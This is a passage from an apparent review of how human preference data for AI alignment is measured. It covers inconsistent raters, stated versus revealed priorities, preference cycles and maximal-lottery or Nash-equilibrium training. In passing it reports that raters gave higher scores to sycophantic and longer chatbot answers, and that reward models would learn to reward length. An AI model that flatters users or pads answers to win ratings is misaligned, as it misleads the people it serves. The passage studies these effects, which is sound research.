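If 75% match, τ is about 0.15, which means that roughly one recorded choice in seven is the reverse of what the respondent prefers. These errors don't cancel out. If 80% of respondents prefer one profile, four times as many people can wrongly vote against it as can wrongly vote for it. Every percentage therefore moves towards 50%, and every AMCE shrinks towards zero. Undoing this takes one division:

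corrected AMCE = observed AMCE / (1 − 2τ)

When 75% of choices match, the correction increases every AMCE by about 41%. Lundgren and Tallberg found a 12-point advantage for AI rules that aim at safety. If their respondents were as consistent as the average in these eight studies, the corrected figure would be about 16 points.

Comparing groups is harder because some groups answer more consistently than others. Suppose warmth raises an answer's chance of being chosen by 14 points among younger raters and 16 points among older ones. If younger raters repeat 70% of their choices and older raters 82%, correcting for inconsistency raises the effects to 22 and 20 points, so the younger raters appear to care more about warmth. Clayton and colleagues compared 1,870 pairs of subgroup AMCEs from the eight studies. The correction widened the gap in 82% of them, narrowed it in about 12% and reversed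 it in 5%. In one study of attitudes to migrants, Republicans had seemed more opposed than Democrats to admitting house cleaners, but after the correction Democrats were more opposed.

### Mistakes, close calls and changes of mind

The correction assumes that there is a definite preference behind each wavering answer. Random utility models, including Bradley-Terry, don't assume this. If the scores of the two profiles differed by about 1.8 points for every respondent, 75% of repeated choices would also match, but no choice would be a mistake. The uncorrected AMCE would then correctly describe how people choose, and it might also predict an election better if voters waver in the same way at the polling station. Researchers can't distinguish a slip from real ambivalence by repeating a question once.

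Clayton and colleagues found little sign that people choose less consistently when the options are close. They tested whether consistency depended on how much two profiles differed, how complicated they were or whether their attributes fitted together, and found differences only in extreme, artificial cases. If consistency did vary in these ways, their method's single value of τ would overcorrect the effects of features that make a choice easy.

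*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found that people were less consistent when the choice was harder. Participants repeatedly decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. If everyone departed from it 20% of the time, two answers from the same person to the same pair would match 68% of the time, so these figures are compatible with those for conjoint surveys. People were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly split.

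The two findings may be compatible. Randomly generated profiles rarely produce a case as lopsided as a patient with seven advantages out of eight. Keswani and colleagues also estimated difficulty separately for each participant, using the importance that person gave to each feature. Two profiles can differ greatly and still appeal equally to one respondent, so a measure based only on their content could miss that the choice was difficult for that person.

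A changed answer is not always an error. Over several sessions, some of Keswani and colleagues' participants began to base their decisions on fewer features, while others seemed to vary at random. A person's second answer may express their values better if they have thought again about who deserves a kidney, or worse if they are tired. Either way, the record contains the same two conflicting choices. Keswani and colleagues conclude that which choice an AI system should follow depends on why the person changed.

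### Repeated judgements of AI answers

Evidence on AI answers is thinner but points in the same direction. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* returned after three days and judged the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so in 74% of the comparisons where they had first called an answer much better, and in 59% where they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, this difference could be due to chance. The researchers still used only the "much better" judgements to train and test their reward model, leaving 291 pairs.

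Larger studies use PRISM, a public dataset in which people from many countries rated chatbot answers from 1 to 100. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of these people back after two years. Participants talked with four chatbots at once, rated each conversation from 0 to 100 and ranked the four. The ratings and the ranking put the same chatbot first in 69% of trials, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The two measures are therefore related, but in almost a third of trials a person's favourite depended on how the researchers asked.

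The same people's general wishes were much more stable. When shown the description of a good AI system that they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But agreeing with one's own words is an easier test than making the same choice again, and 47% edited the text when given the chance.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, suspect that many ratings don't correspond to any preference. They found 683 cases in which a PRISM participant had rated two identical or nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of these the ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Political scientists call answers like these non-attitudes, a term that goes back to Philip Converse's work in the 1960s on people who answer survey questions without having an opinion.

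Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of 44 such conflicts over identical exchanges as non-attitudes. They attributed another 14 to preferences formed on the spot, as when someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps finding it balanced the first time and evasive the second. These labels rest largely on the topic of the exchange, since the ratings don't show what the person was thinking. PRISM participants also saw several answers side by side. The person who rated the reply to "Hello" may have given it 100 next to poor answers and 10 next to better ones, in which case they had a preference but no fixed scale.

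Ghafouri and colleagues also looked at ratings of how harmful a prompt is. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. When the researchers removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, because the more consistent annotators gave higher ratings. The link between consistency and high ratings may be partly arithmetic, since a person who rates almost everything at 100 can't be very inconsistent.

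### What ratings of AI answers reward

A stable preference can depend on something other than the quality a researcher has in mind. In the first round of Kirk and colleagues' experiment, participants saw one reply from each of four chatbots and picked the best. Each additional 100 characters in a reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being picked. After the full conversations, participants also gave higher ratings to sycophantic chatbots, which flatter and agree too readily, than to others with replies of similar length. But in Bharadwaj and colleagues' controlled pairs, people showed almost no preference for flattery, so some of the higher ratings may have had other causes.

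Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what earned high ratings in the original PRISM data with what the same people said they wanted. Before talking to any chatbot, participants had rated how important it was to them that an AI system be factual, helpful, creative, safe and so on. The analysis covered seven of these attributes and 29,347 answers from 21 language models, rated by 1,396 participants.

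For each attribute they computed a text proxy, a simple measure meant to stand in for it. For example, the proxy for being factual and informative counted numbers and capitalised words. They also measured five features that the survey hadn't mentioned, including length, lists and headings, and phrases typical of refusals. Their model compared answers to the same prompt and adjusted for which language model had written each one. The table gives the change in rating that went with an increase of one standard deviation in some of these features:

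| Feature | Did the survey ask about it? | Change in rating, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Similarity to the prompt | Yes, as helpfulness and relevance | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Absence of defects such as cut-off text | Yes, as good writing and coherence | +1.58 |
| Words of caution | Yes, as safety | +0.05 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | No | −2.14 |

The model and the answer's position on the screen together explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding the seven text proxies raised this to 22.6%, and adding the five unmentioned features instead of the proxies raised it to 23.1%.

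Answer length was not randomised, so the 5.56 points may include the effect of other things that longer answers contain. Participants also found longer answers more factual and informative. A reader who values information but can't check every claim may use length to judge how much information an answer contains. A reward model fitted to these ratings would still learn to reward length, even in answers that use more words to say the same thing.

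### What people said they wanted

If ratings express values, people who put more emphasis on factual answers should rate them higher. Chen and colleagues found no reliable sign of this with the text proxies. On average, a person's priorities made almost no difference to how strongly the matching proxy influenced their ratings.

The result changed when Chen and colleagues measured the attributes using other participants' ratings. After each conversation, participants had rated their favorite answer on attributes such as factuality, helpfulness and creativity. The researchers used these ratings to calculate each language model's reputation for each attribute, excluding the participants whose ratings they wanted to explain. People who placed a high priority on an attribute gave higher ratings to models with a reputation for it. Averaged over the seven attributes, the link was 0.85 rating points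 for reputations and 0.00 for text proxies in the same analysis. The link disappeared when the researchers deliberately mismatched priorities and reputations, for instance by pairing a priority on safety with a reputation for creativity.

A reputation averages many people's views, so it is more reliable than a word count for a single answer. This could explain part of its advantage. The 21 models' reputations for different attributes were also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.92, which makes it hard to tell one attribute from another.

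Some participants brought up length themselves in written comments on earlier conversations. Those who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their later ratings, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Their priorities among the seven surveyed attributes didn't predict this. To learn whether someone likes long answers, developers would therefore do better to ask about length than to infer it from a wish for informative answers.

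None of this information helped much in predicting individual choices. A simple model with the same weights for everyone correctly ordered 65.8% of new pairs of answers. Adding the most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while using a more flexible model without personal information raised it by 1.11 points.

This doesn't show that people want the same things. Chen and colleagues estimate that the weight on length averages 0.23 and varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers shorter answers. The difficulty is to find out which one. When Chen and colleagues estimated each participant's weights twice, from two random halves of their conversations, the estimates had a correlation of only 0.02 on average. With a median of six conversations per person, that is what one would expect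 even if people's weights differed as much as estimated. (Developers who want to build personalised models face the same shortage of data.)

PRISM contains ratings, which provide more information than comparisons do, so individual weights would presumably be even harder to recover from the same number of comparisons.

### Poor self-knowledge, poor measures or preferences formed on the spot

Psychologists have long known that people often can't tell what influences their judgements. That could explain why stated priorities and ratings diverge, but it probably isn't the full explanation, because people whose comments asked for shorter answers did reward length less. Participants also gave reasons for their choices, which closely matched the qualities they said they saw in the chosen answer. This match is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because they reported the reasons and qualities together,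 after the conversation, and may have inferred both from having liked the answer.

Poor measures clearly account for part of the gap. The count of numbers and capitalised words had almost no relation to how factual an answer seemed to its reader, so people's failure to reward a higher count is weak evidence about whether they value facts. The better match with reputations also fits this explanation. If Chen and colleagues had used only the text proxies, they might have concluded that people don't reward what they claim to want.

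There is also some evidence that people form their preferences during the task. Length mattered more after long prompts and in conversations about controversial subjects. For most features, a person's weights varied between conversations at least as much as they differed from other people's. But preferences formed entirely during the task wouldn't show the stable individual differences that Chen and colleagues estimate for length. The PRISM data can't show how much each explanation contributes. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that would ask people in advance about both independently assessed qualities and surface features, then vary the two separately.

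The remedy depends on the explanation. If the measures are poor, the researcher can replace word counts with people's judgments of whether each answer is factual or kind. If raters form their preferences during the task, better measures won't help, and the researcher needs to vary the situation and see which preferences persist.

### Why a preference is not yet a value

Even if comparisons measured preferences perfectly, there would be a philosophical objection to treating those preferences as values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 research papers, found that most of them don't define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this is a mistake, because people construct their preferences from values and reasons. A record of a preference leaves out the values and reasons behind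 it.

A rater's choice between answers to the tenant's question may not show what the rater values. Two raters may both want the tenant to keep the flat but choose opposite answers, because one thinks negotiating is safer and the other thinks refusing is. Two others may both choose the warm answer, one out of concern for an anxious tenant and the other because a polite tone makes the adviser look professional. Those two would disagree about a warm answer that looked unprofessional.

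Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that some values may have no common measure. A rater who finds one answer more honest and the other kinder may have no view on how much honesty a given amount of kindness is worth. The rater must still choose, and developers then train the reward model as if the rater had weighed both on a single scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that developers confuse judgements about a particular norm with overall preferences. A rater told to pick the less harmful answer is applying that standard and may personally prefer the other answer.

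They propose instead to align each AI system with standards suited to its role, such as that of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. They still think learning a reward from people's choices can work for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Choosing between two summaries of a lease may be such a task, but a general-purpose assistant handles a much wider range of tasks.

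The best defense of comparison data is that choices can be evidence of values without being values themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt existing data, but they name four signs of a genuine preference: it stays the same over time, stays the same when the wording changes, predicts what the person does, and fits with the person's related attitudes. Preferences that pass these tests, they write, "likely capture something meaningful about what annotators value." They accept that even an inconsistent choice can be informative, since a rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak but measurable preference. A researcher can also test competing reasons for a choice, for example by showing a rater who likes warm answers one that is warm but unprofessional.

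Asking people to agree on standards doesn't avoid measurement problems either, because those standards would also have to come from people's stated judgements. In the dispute over self-driving cars, changing the wording moved support for equal treatment by as much as 27 points.

This reply justifies inferring values from a well-designed series of choices, but not from a single comparison. Even with more choices, the inference can fail because people can choose consistently in ways they don't endorse. Moral Machine users tended to save people of high social status, yet set their sliders to equality when asked about status directly. Awad and colleagues think these users would probably be unhappy if carmakers acted on their choices. Even if a model fitted to those choices predicted the next one well, it would be wrong about what the users thought a car should do.

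## Checking for preference cycles

Raters can choose sincerely and still prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking fits such a cycle, and no reward model can reproduce it, because the model would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A.

Suppose a developer collects 30 choices for each pair of three answers to the tenant. A beats B by 20 to 10, B beats C by 20 to 10, and C beats A by 20 to 10. This record has several possible explanations:

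- One rater made all 90 choices and has cyclic preferences, with some slips.
- Thirty raters each judged every pair. Each of them has a consistent ranking, but the rankings differ.
- Nobody has a preference, and the cycle is an accident.

This cycle is unlikely to be an accident. If every choice were a coin toss, only about one dataset in 4,000 would contain a cycle with majorities this large. But with three choices per pair instead of 30, coin tosses would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

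If the dataset identifies the raters, the developer can check whether each rater's three choices are consistent. Without that information, the developer can't tell whether a cycle comes from one rater whose choices are inconsistent or from several consistent raters who disagree.

### Cycles in one person's choices

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky had people compare five gambles two at a time. Each person saw all ten pairs 20 times, with other questions in between. People didn't always repeat their choices, so Tversky treated one gamble as preferred to another if the person chose it most of the time. The preferences should then satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, which means that someone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, should choose A over C at least half the time. Tversky reported violations, and many later studies did too.

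*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) argues that such violations don't show that anyone has cyclic preferences. In its example, a student repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places. She picks the alumni centre (A) over the library (B), the library over the coffee shop (C), and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each 20 times out of 30. She always picks the place nearer to where she is teaching, so her ranking is consistent within each day but changes from ABC on Mondays to BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays.

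Regenwetter and colleagues therefore propose another condition, the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Anyone who follows some ranking on each occasion satisfies the inequality, however often the ranking changes. The adviser's figures give exactly 1, which is the limit. Another adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time, which gives 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. No mixture of rankings can produce these figures, even though they look more orderly than the first adviser's. A ranking that puts C above A must also put B above A or C above B, and each of those happens 10% of the time. A mixture of rankings can therefore put C above A at most 20% of the time, but this adviser chooses C over A 30% of the time.

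Regenwetter and colleagues applied this condition to Tversky's data and to many later human and animal studies, and found about as many violations as chance alone would produce. Changing rankings could therefore explain the choices, but this result does not show that the rankings actually changed.

Someone with consistent preferences can also violate the triangle inequality. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, describe a person who always ranks the options ABC but chooses wrongly 5% of the time between A and B, 5% between B and C, and 25% between A and C. The sum is 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15, which exceeds the inequality's limit of 1. Researchers therefore can't tell from choice frequencies whether someone's preferences are cyclic without making assumptions about the errors.

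### What response times add

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues add a second kind of data, the time each choice took. They rely on a well-established finding that people choose faster when they prefer one option more strongly. Their method takes all the choices that one person made between A and B and concludes that the person prefers A if

P(A) × F_A(t) ≥ P(B) × F_B(t) for every time limit t

P(A) is the share of occasions on which the person chose A, and F_A(t) is the share of those A choices that took no longer than t. A must be chosen at least as often as the alternative within one second, within two seconds, and within every other time limit.

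Suppose someone chooses A more often but on average prefers B. The rarer B choices must then come from moments of strong preference, so they should be fast, and B would lead among the quickest choices. If A choices instead outnumber B choices within every time limit, no distribution of errors can reconcile the data with an average preference for B.

The adviser's choices show how the method avoids finding a cycle where there is none. The 20 times she chose the alumni centre over the library, the two were next to each other in her ranking that day. The 10 times she chose the library, it ranked first and the alumni centre last. If people decide faster when the gap is bigger, her fastest choices will mostly favour the library, and the method will yield no conclusion. Someone with a real cycle would be slow mainly when choosing against it.

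Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments on simple lotteries. In the first, 60 people made 960 choices each, and in the second, 30 people made 200 each. The researchers looked at loops of lotteries, such as A, B, C and back to A. The method could determine every preference in 21% of the loops in the first experiment and 54% in the second. Of these loops, 19% in the first experiment and 14% in the second were cyclic, and the rest fitted a ranking. These percentages are not the proportion of apparent cycles that turned out to be real. The proportion of cyclic loops varied widely between people, from 2% to 40% in the first experiment and from 0% to 50% in the second.

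In the most common cycles, people repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, but when they compared the first and last lotteries directly, they preferred the first because it offered much more money. Something similar could happen with written answers. A rater might prefer B to A and C to B because each is slightly more thorough than the previous answer and hardly any longer, yet prefer A to C because C is far too long.

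The two experiments are good evidence that individuals can have cyclic preferences, but the percentages may not carry over to chatbot answers. Both experiments were designed to study violations of transitivity, and each person judged the same pair at least 20 times. A rater who read the same two chatbot answers that often would soon choose from memory.

### When majorities form a cycle

If we replace the adviser's three teaching days with three raters, we get the standard example of a cycle in a group:

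| Rater | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The two-to-one majorities form a cycle, even though each rater's own preferences are consistent. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) uses a similar group of three to show why the Bradley-Terry assumption can fail for a dataset even if every individual's preferences are transitive.

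Each answer wins three of its six votes, so all three have the same Borda score and therefore the same fitted score. The Bradley-Terry model predicts 50% for every pair, although the raters actually split 67% to 33% on each one. It would give the same scores and predictions if all three raters were indifferent. Training a language model on these scores would not change its behavior. If it gave answer A 80% of the time before training, it would still do so afterwards, although two of the three raters prefer C to A.

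If majority preferences form a cycle, no reward model can agree with all of them, whether or not it is a Bradley-Terry model. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, apart from ties, scores that agree with every majority exist exactly when there is no majority cycle. But fitting a Bradley-Terry model doesn't always produce such scores. The five raters in the earlier example had no majority cycle, but the fitted scores contradicted the majority's preference on tone.

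### Splitting the data into a ranking and a cycle

A developer can start looking for cycles by comparing each observed win rate with the one predicted by a fitted Bradley-Terry model. Suppose A beats B in 70% of choices, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 60%. The model predicts 53%, 53% and 43%, so all three predictions are 17 points too low. Errors in the same direction all the way around the loop suggest a cycle.

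The Hodge decomposition measures how large the cycle is by dividing the data into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part. For three answers, the calculation takes four steps.

1. Take the log-odds of each result, going round the loop. They are ln(70/30) = 0.85 for A over B, 0.85 for B over C, and ln(60/40) = 0.41 for C over A.
2. Add them up. If the Bradley-Terry model held, they would be the score differences r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A), which always add up to zero. Here they add up to 2.10.
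3. Divide the sum by three. The result, 0.70, is the cyclic part of each pair.
4. Subtract the cyclic part from each log-odds. What remains is the ranking part.

| Pair | Observed share | Bradley-Terry prediction | Log-odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 53% | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| B over C | 70% | 53% | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| C over A | 60% | 43% | 0.41 | −0.29 | 0.70 |

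The ranking part corresponds to scores of 0.15 for A, 0 for B and −0.15 for C. The usual fit gives 0.13, 0 and −0.13, because it minimises the logistic loss instead of squared errors. The squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the log-odds, so the cyclic part accounts for 92% of the total. For the three raters with rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, that share would be 100%, and for indifferent raters both parts would be zero.

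With more answers, each answer's score is the sum of its log-odds against all the others, divided by the number of answers. The cyclic part is what remains after subtracting the score differences from the log-odds. If some pairs are missing, the developer has to fit the scores by least squares. Unanimous results need a small adjustment towards 50%, since their log-odds are infinite. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) builds the same kind of split into a statistical model of the comparisons.

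A cyclic part above zero doesn't always mean there is a cycle. In the earlier example, where half the raters valued three answers at 4, 2 and 0 and the other half were indifferent, the win rates of 69%, 69% and 74% give a cyclic part of about 0.18 per pair, but A beats both B and C, and B beats C. The developer therefore also needs to check whether the observed majorities form a cycle.

The number of cycles is a poor measure of how many of a rater's choices depart from a consistent ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of a person who ranks 102 shapes, numbered 0 to 101, in numerical order but reverses a single pair. Reversing 0 and 2 creates one cycle of three shapes, while reversing 0 and 101 creates 100 such cycles.

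### Why sparse comparisons settle little

Checking for cycles requires at least three answers to the same prompt, with every pair compared. Many preference datasets contain only two answers per prompt, so no cycle can appear in them. If raters have compared answer A with B and B with C but never A with C, some set of scores for the three answers will always fit the results perfectly.

Even when every pair has been labelled, one label per pair is only weak evidence about whether the raters' preferences form a cycle. If a random rater labelled each pair, the three-rater group would produce a cycle 33% of the time. Indifferent raters would produce one 25% of the time, and raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model, with each answer scoring 1 point above the next, would produce one 13% of the time. A developer would need many such triples, or many labels per pair, to tell these cases apart.

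Small samples can also create cycles that disappear with more data. In *Game Arena* (2026), eight AI models played games against each other, and the full results contained no cycles. But when the researchers drew samples of 1,000 games, they found about two cycles per sample. The games produced wins and losses rather than preferences, but small samples of preference data have the same statistical problem.

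Finding no cycle doesn't prove that a ranking exists. Most tests assume a ranking and look for evidence against it, so a lack of data counts in favour of the ranking. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead assumes a violation of transitivity and measures how far the data are from the closest pattern that contains one.

Suppose that raters make 100 choices for each of three pairs of answers, and that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C by 60 to 40 each time. These results fit a ranking, but the raters' true preferences would not if the true split between A and C were 50–50 or slightly in C's favour. The test statistic is 4.03, just below the 4.23 needed for a 5% error rate, so 300 choices are not enough to establish a ranking of the three answers. They would be enough if every pair split 61 to 39.

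Toyoda simulated the test with between 100 and 900 comparisons per pair and left datasets with uneven or missing pairs to future work. Testing ten answers to one prompt with 100 comparisons per pair would require 4,500 human judgements. A developer can realistically do this for a few important prompts, but not for a whole training set.

### How often human raters produce cycles

The most direct recent measurement comes from *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), in which professional designers compared posters, logos and other designs by four image models. Two groups of five designers each judged several criteria, such as typography or colour, with 80 prompts for each criterion. The majority preferences contained a cycle on 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion. Five people who ranked the four pictures at random would produce a cycle on 21% of prompts.

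Zhu and colleagues calculated comparable figures for groups of five drawn from older datasets. Majorities formed cycles in 6% of cases for photo-style AI images, 11% for types of sushi and 15% for films.

These figures are better evidence about small panels than about designers in general. Almost half of the pairs in the design study split three to two, so one different vote would have changed the majority in each of those pairs. A larger panel would probably remove some of the cycles, but it could create new ones.

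Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share a weak common ranking and don't fall into factions. The low rate of cycles suggests that the designers weren't choosing at random. It is weaker evidence against factions, because only some kinds of faction produce cycles. If three designers rank the pictures ABCD and two rank them DCBA, the group is deeply divided, but the majority always follows the larger faction, so no cycle appears.

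No individual designer's choices contained a cycle. However, the designers kept choosing until their ranking was settled, which may have discouraged or removed cycles.

There is less evidence for written answers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) noted that there was no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) had to construct cycles to test models that can represent them. It compared three answers in pairs, using a different criterion for each pair, such as honesty or helpfulness, so that each answer won once. The test shows that the models can learn a cycle, but it isn't evidence that human raters produce cycles.

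Human votes on chatbots suggest that cycles needn't prevent a clear winner. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena) and found that GPT-4 beat every other selected model, even though the votes didn't satisfy stricter assumptions about ordering. But these win rates combine votes on many prompts. If the answers to one prompt formed a cycle in one direction and those to another formed a cycle in the opposite direction, neither cycle would appear in the average.

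Published training data may also understate how common cycles are, because some developers remove them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects labels, or gives them less weight, when they form a cycle that contradicts a trusted reward model. This makes sense if the cycle comes from mistakes, but if it comes from raters with different, individually consistent rankings, the correction deletes the evidence that they disagree.

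### Cycles in AI judges' verdicts

Many published figures on cycles describe AI judges, not people. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) presents 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers, but it tests transitivity in language models acting as judges.

The earlier paper *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) shows that the frequency of cycles depends on both the judge and the answers being compared. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were cyclic on 4% of prompts when the three competing models differed clearly in quality, and on 8% when they were about equally good. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo gave cyclic verdicts on 21% to 23% of prompts, close to the 25% expected from coin tosses. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all prompts, the cycles disappeared from the comparison of 20 models. Averaging human votes could hide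 cycles in the same way.

Some of these cycles come from position bias, the tendency to favour an option because it comes first or because it comes second. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which studied choices by 20 AI models, found that cycles were more likely in models with a strong position bias and rarer in more capable models. Other cycles may have the same cause as the adviser's. According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), a mixture of several consistent rankings predicts AI models' choices better than a single ranking.

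A developer who uses AI judges should check their verdicts for cycles, since those verdicts often become training labels. But these percentages don't estimate how often human raters' preferences would form cycles.

### Choosing answers by lottery

If a majority cycle is real, no single answer can satisfy every majority. One response is to drop scores and use the pairwise preferences directly. A maximal lottery does this by giving each answer a probability, chosen so that no alternative would beat the lottery on average.

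The margin between two answers is the share of raters who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. Among the three raters from the earlier example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by a margin of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

- A policy that always gives answer A loses to one that always gives C, by a margin of 1/3. Always giving B or C fails in the same way.
- A policy that gives A half the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each, still loses to C. Its average margin is ½ × (−1/3) + ¼ × 1/3 + ¼ × 0 = −1/12.
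- A policy that gives each answer a third of the time can't lose. Against A, for instance, it ties when it gives A, loses by 1/3 when it gives B and wins by 1/3 when it gives C, for an average of zero.

The maximal lottery therefore gives each answer a probability of one third. When the margins differ, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the example with 70%, 70% and 60%, the margins are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which gives A and C 40% each and B 20%. If the model starts with equal probabilities, ordinary training on the Bradley-Terry scores with β at 0.1 would instead give A 75%, B 20% and C 5%, even though 60% of raters prefer C to A.

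A language model can give too many possible answers to list, so developers have to approximate the lottery. Nash learning from human feedback does this in two stages. First, the developer fits a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the chance that a rater prefers the first. Because this model doesn't have to give each answer a score, it can represent a cycle. Second, the developer trains the language model against answers from its own earlier versions. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy can beat.

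Suppose the language model starts by giving answer A 80% of the time, and B and C 10% each. Against this mixture, A wins 50% of comparisons, B 38% and C 62%, so training makes C more common. Once C is common, B does well because it beats C, and then A does well because it beats B. The model may keep cycling through the answers, but with suitably small steps its average over time approaches one third each. As in ordinary RLHF, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Halpern and colleagues note that the game with this penalty has exactly one equilibrium. The weaker the penalty, the further this equilibrium moves from the starting mixture toward the lottery of one third each.

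### What the lottery costs

Comparing every pair of answers takes more computation than scoring each answer separately. For 100 candidate answers, a reward model computes 100 scores, whereas a preference model compares 4,950 pairs. The developer also loses the single number that shows how an answer ranks against all the others.

With a lottery, two tenants who ask the same question may also get opposite advice. Such randomness hardly matters for a poem, but it is difficult to defend for legal advice. And whichever answer is drawn, two of the three raters would have preferred the same other answer.

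The lottery doesn't protect minorities when there is no cycle. If one answer beats every other by a majority, it gets a probability of 100%, however narrow the majorities are. For the five raters, the winner is the blunt answer recommending negotiation, which two of them rank last.

Near-duplicates also remain a problem. An exact copy of A would share A's one-third chance of being chosen, but Halpern and colleagues point out that even extremely close copies can affect the lottery. If A′ differs from A by one word, has the same results against B and C, and beats A by 51% to 49%, it takes the whole third and A gets nothing. If 2% of raters then switched from A′ to A, A would get the whole third back.

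There is little evidence yet on how much real raters would gain. Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared RLHF with methods designed to imitate maximal lotteries, but they used artificial preferences among three colours, where they knew the true majorities. With real comparisons, the preference model has to learn the cycles from the data. If it has only a few labels per pair, it may learn cycles that are due to chance, and the language model will then vary its advice for no good reason.

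## Establishing how strongly raters care

Suppose that raters who rent their own homes compare two more answers to the tenant. Answer X includes a paragraph on emergency housing aid, and answer Y leaves it out. For 80% of the raters the paragraph is a slight annoyance, and they favour Y by a utility gap of 1, where utility is a number for how good an answer is for that rater. The other 20% may soon need the aid, and they favour X by a gap of 6. If each rater follows the Bradley-Terry model, with personal utilities in place of the fitted scores, then

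share choosing Y = 0.8 × σ(1) + 0.2 × σ(−6) = 58.5%

average gap = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4

Most choices go to Y, but raters would be better off on average with X. Suppose instead that every rater favours Y by about 0.345. Y again gets 58.5% of the choices, but it is now the better answer for everybody. A reward model fitted to either dataset scores Y 0.345 points above X, and adding more raters does not change this.

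Strengthening an already strong preference barely changes the share. If the minority's gap were 60 instead of 6, Y's share would fall only from 58.53% to 58.48%, while the average gap would fall from −0.4 to −11.2. A rater with a gap of 6 already picks X 99.8% of the time, so a stronger preference can barely raise that rate.

### Comparing one rater's utility with another's

The average of −0.4 is meaningful only if a gap of 6 for one rater is six times as large as a gap of 1 for another. In the Bradley-Terry model, each person's unit is the gap at which that person picks the better answer 73% of the time. Comparing raters also requires assuming that their units are equal. A careful rater and a hasty one may have the same amount at stake, but the careful one chooses more consistently and so appears to have the larger gap.

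Suppose the 20% really have a gap of 3 but choose twice as sharply as everyone else. Their choices would be the same, but the average would now be 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 in favour of Y. Even a complete record of every rater's choices couldn't distinguish the two cases.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, explain why it is useful to assume that utilities can be compared between people. Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting procedure satisfies a short list of efficiency and fairness conditions. In 1977 d'Aspremont and Gevers traced this result to the premise that utilities only rank options and can't be compared between people. If they can be compared to some extent, a rule such as maximising average utility becomes possible. That is a reason to want comparable utilities, but it doesn't show that raters' utilities are comparable.

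Shirali and colleagues give a technical reason for aiming at average utility rather than, for example, the welfare of the worst-off rater. Adding 10 to all of one rater's utilities doesn't change that rater's choices or how the answers rank by average utility, but it can change which rater is worst off, and therefore which answer is best for the worst-off rater. They still call how to combine utilities a social and policy question, since a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

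### Why anonymous choices can't settle the average

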